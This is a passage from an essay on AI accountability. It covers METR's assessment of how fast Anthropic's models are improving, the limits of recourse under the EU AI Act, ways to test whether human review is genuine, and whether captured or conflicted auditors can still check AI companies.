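Someone with no technical training can still conclude from this episode that Anthropic has very probably been improving its models faster than before. All of METR's published ways of analysing the scores point in that direction, and White wrote that the company broadly agrees. That agreement adds only modest support, since fast progress may impress investors as well as alarm regulators. The estimate of "about twice as fast" is much less certain because it depends on evidence that outsiders can't inspect, so a reader who accepts it is mostly trusting METR's judgement.

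Readers also have good reason to think that Anthropic's public account in August was more reassuring than its private one. This is the most valuable result for the public, because comparing the two texts requires access more than technical skill, and only an outsider who had seen both could have reported it.

None of this shows that Claude is safe, or that its answer about a headache is right. METR's assessment concerned the speed of research.

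### A decision that somebody can change

Even a perfect audit wouldn't show whether the Vienna applicant's own refusal was a mistake. Suppose the bank has mixed up the records of 50 of the 1,000 people it refused, and a regulator finds out and publishes the figure. She now knows she has a 5 per cent chance of being one of them. To get the loan, she needs someone to look at her file and the power to make the bank act on what they find.

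Recourse therefore requires more than information, however good the information is. For example, when a listed high-risk AI system contributes to a decision that significantly affects someone, Article 86 of the AI Act entitles them to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. It does not oblige the organisation to reconsider. The article also applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so it may add little for the loan applicant. The consumer credit rules already give her an explanation, a chance to reply and a human review.

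A human review also adds nothing if the employee only opens the same record, sees the same score and confirms the refusal. If reviewers uphold 99 per cent of refusals, either the model is excellent or the reviewers defer to it. A regulator could find out which by slipping in files with known errors and comparing how often reviewers overturn those and how often they overturn sound refusals. If they overturn 80 per cent of the planted errors and 5 per cent of the sound refusals, the difference of 75 percentage points shows that they can tell the two apart, whereas a rate of 5 per cent for both would mean the review is a formality.

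Appeals and audits also complement each other. Many people never appeal, because they are busy or don't suspect an error, but an audit can find a mistake that affected all of them. An auditor could also use 35 complaints about the same kind of mix-up to decide where to look. A regulator with the power to stop a product can then protect people who have never heard of the complaints.

### Who checks the checkers?

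*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) rejects the arrangement between Anthropic and METR altogether. It quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. METR takes no cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which is worth money. It has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's recent funding to a charitable funder whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. Anthropic can also end METR's access at any time, whereas a bank cannot end its regulator's access.

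Gyges claimed in September, before METR published its disagreement with Anthropic, that METR cannot be a meaningful check. That claim now looks too strong, but METR's own disclosures support several of Gyges's worries. One member of the team had been discussing a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. METR (2026) also drafted a summary of its evaluation for the Claude Mythos 5.1 system card. Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved the final text, and readers of the card can't see any changes it made.

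Some findings from such an auditor are useful even if it has been captured. Suppose that 20 of 100 companies have a serious problem, and that an honest auditor would find and report it 80 per cent of the time and never raise a false alarm. If all the auditors are honest, about 5 per cent of the companies with a clean report have a problem. If half of the auditors approve everything, about 13 per cent do. The critical reports are all still true, because a captured auditor has no reason to invent faults. METR's criticisms of Anthropic's risk reports are therefore more credible than its agreement that the risk was low, though a captured auditor might also publish minor criticisms to look independent.

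Replacing private evaluators with public bodies would remove some conflicts of interest but not all. When the chair of ARIA, a British public research funder, took a senior role at Anthropic and planned to stay on as chair, the head of a Commons committee saw "a clear conflict of interest" and wrote to ask the minister what safeguards exist (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). ARIA doesn't regulate AI, but officials and regulators may also hope to work for the companies they deal with.

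The public also has doubts about public bodies. In the British survey, 83 per cent worried about public sector organisations sharing their data with private companies to train AI. This is consistent with the demand for regulators with strong powers, because a person can want a regulator to be able to stop a dangerous product without being sure that it would. Someone who distrusts both companies and governments has a good reason to want several checkers with different funders, since each might expose what another overlooks.

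Lay people can also judge a checker without judging its technical work. They, or a journalist on their behalf, can find out who pays it, who can dismiss it, who edits its reports, whether it has ever published something the company disliked, and how the company responded. These signs can mislead, and a clever company could fake some of them. But they are far easier to assess than a benchmark index, and they partly address Pamuk's complaint that transparency leaves citizens dependent on experts.

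These checks don't address the concern that experts may take over decisions that belong to everyone. Half of the respondents in the British survey felt that current decisions about AI did not represent their views and values. An evaluator can measure how fast a company is automating its research, but whether it should go that fast is not a technical question, and neither is whether an employment agency should score job-seekers at all. Elected bodies or citizens' juries could decide how much risk is acceptable, and auditors could then measure whether a company stays within that limit. As they stand, the Illinois audits will test each developer largely against a framework that the developer wrote.
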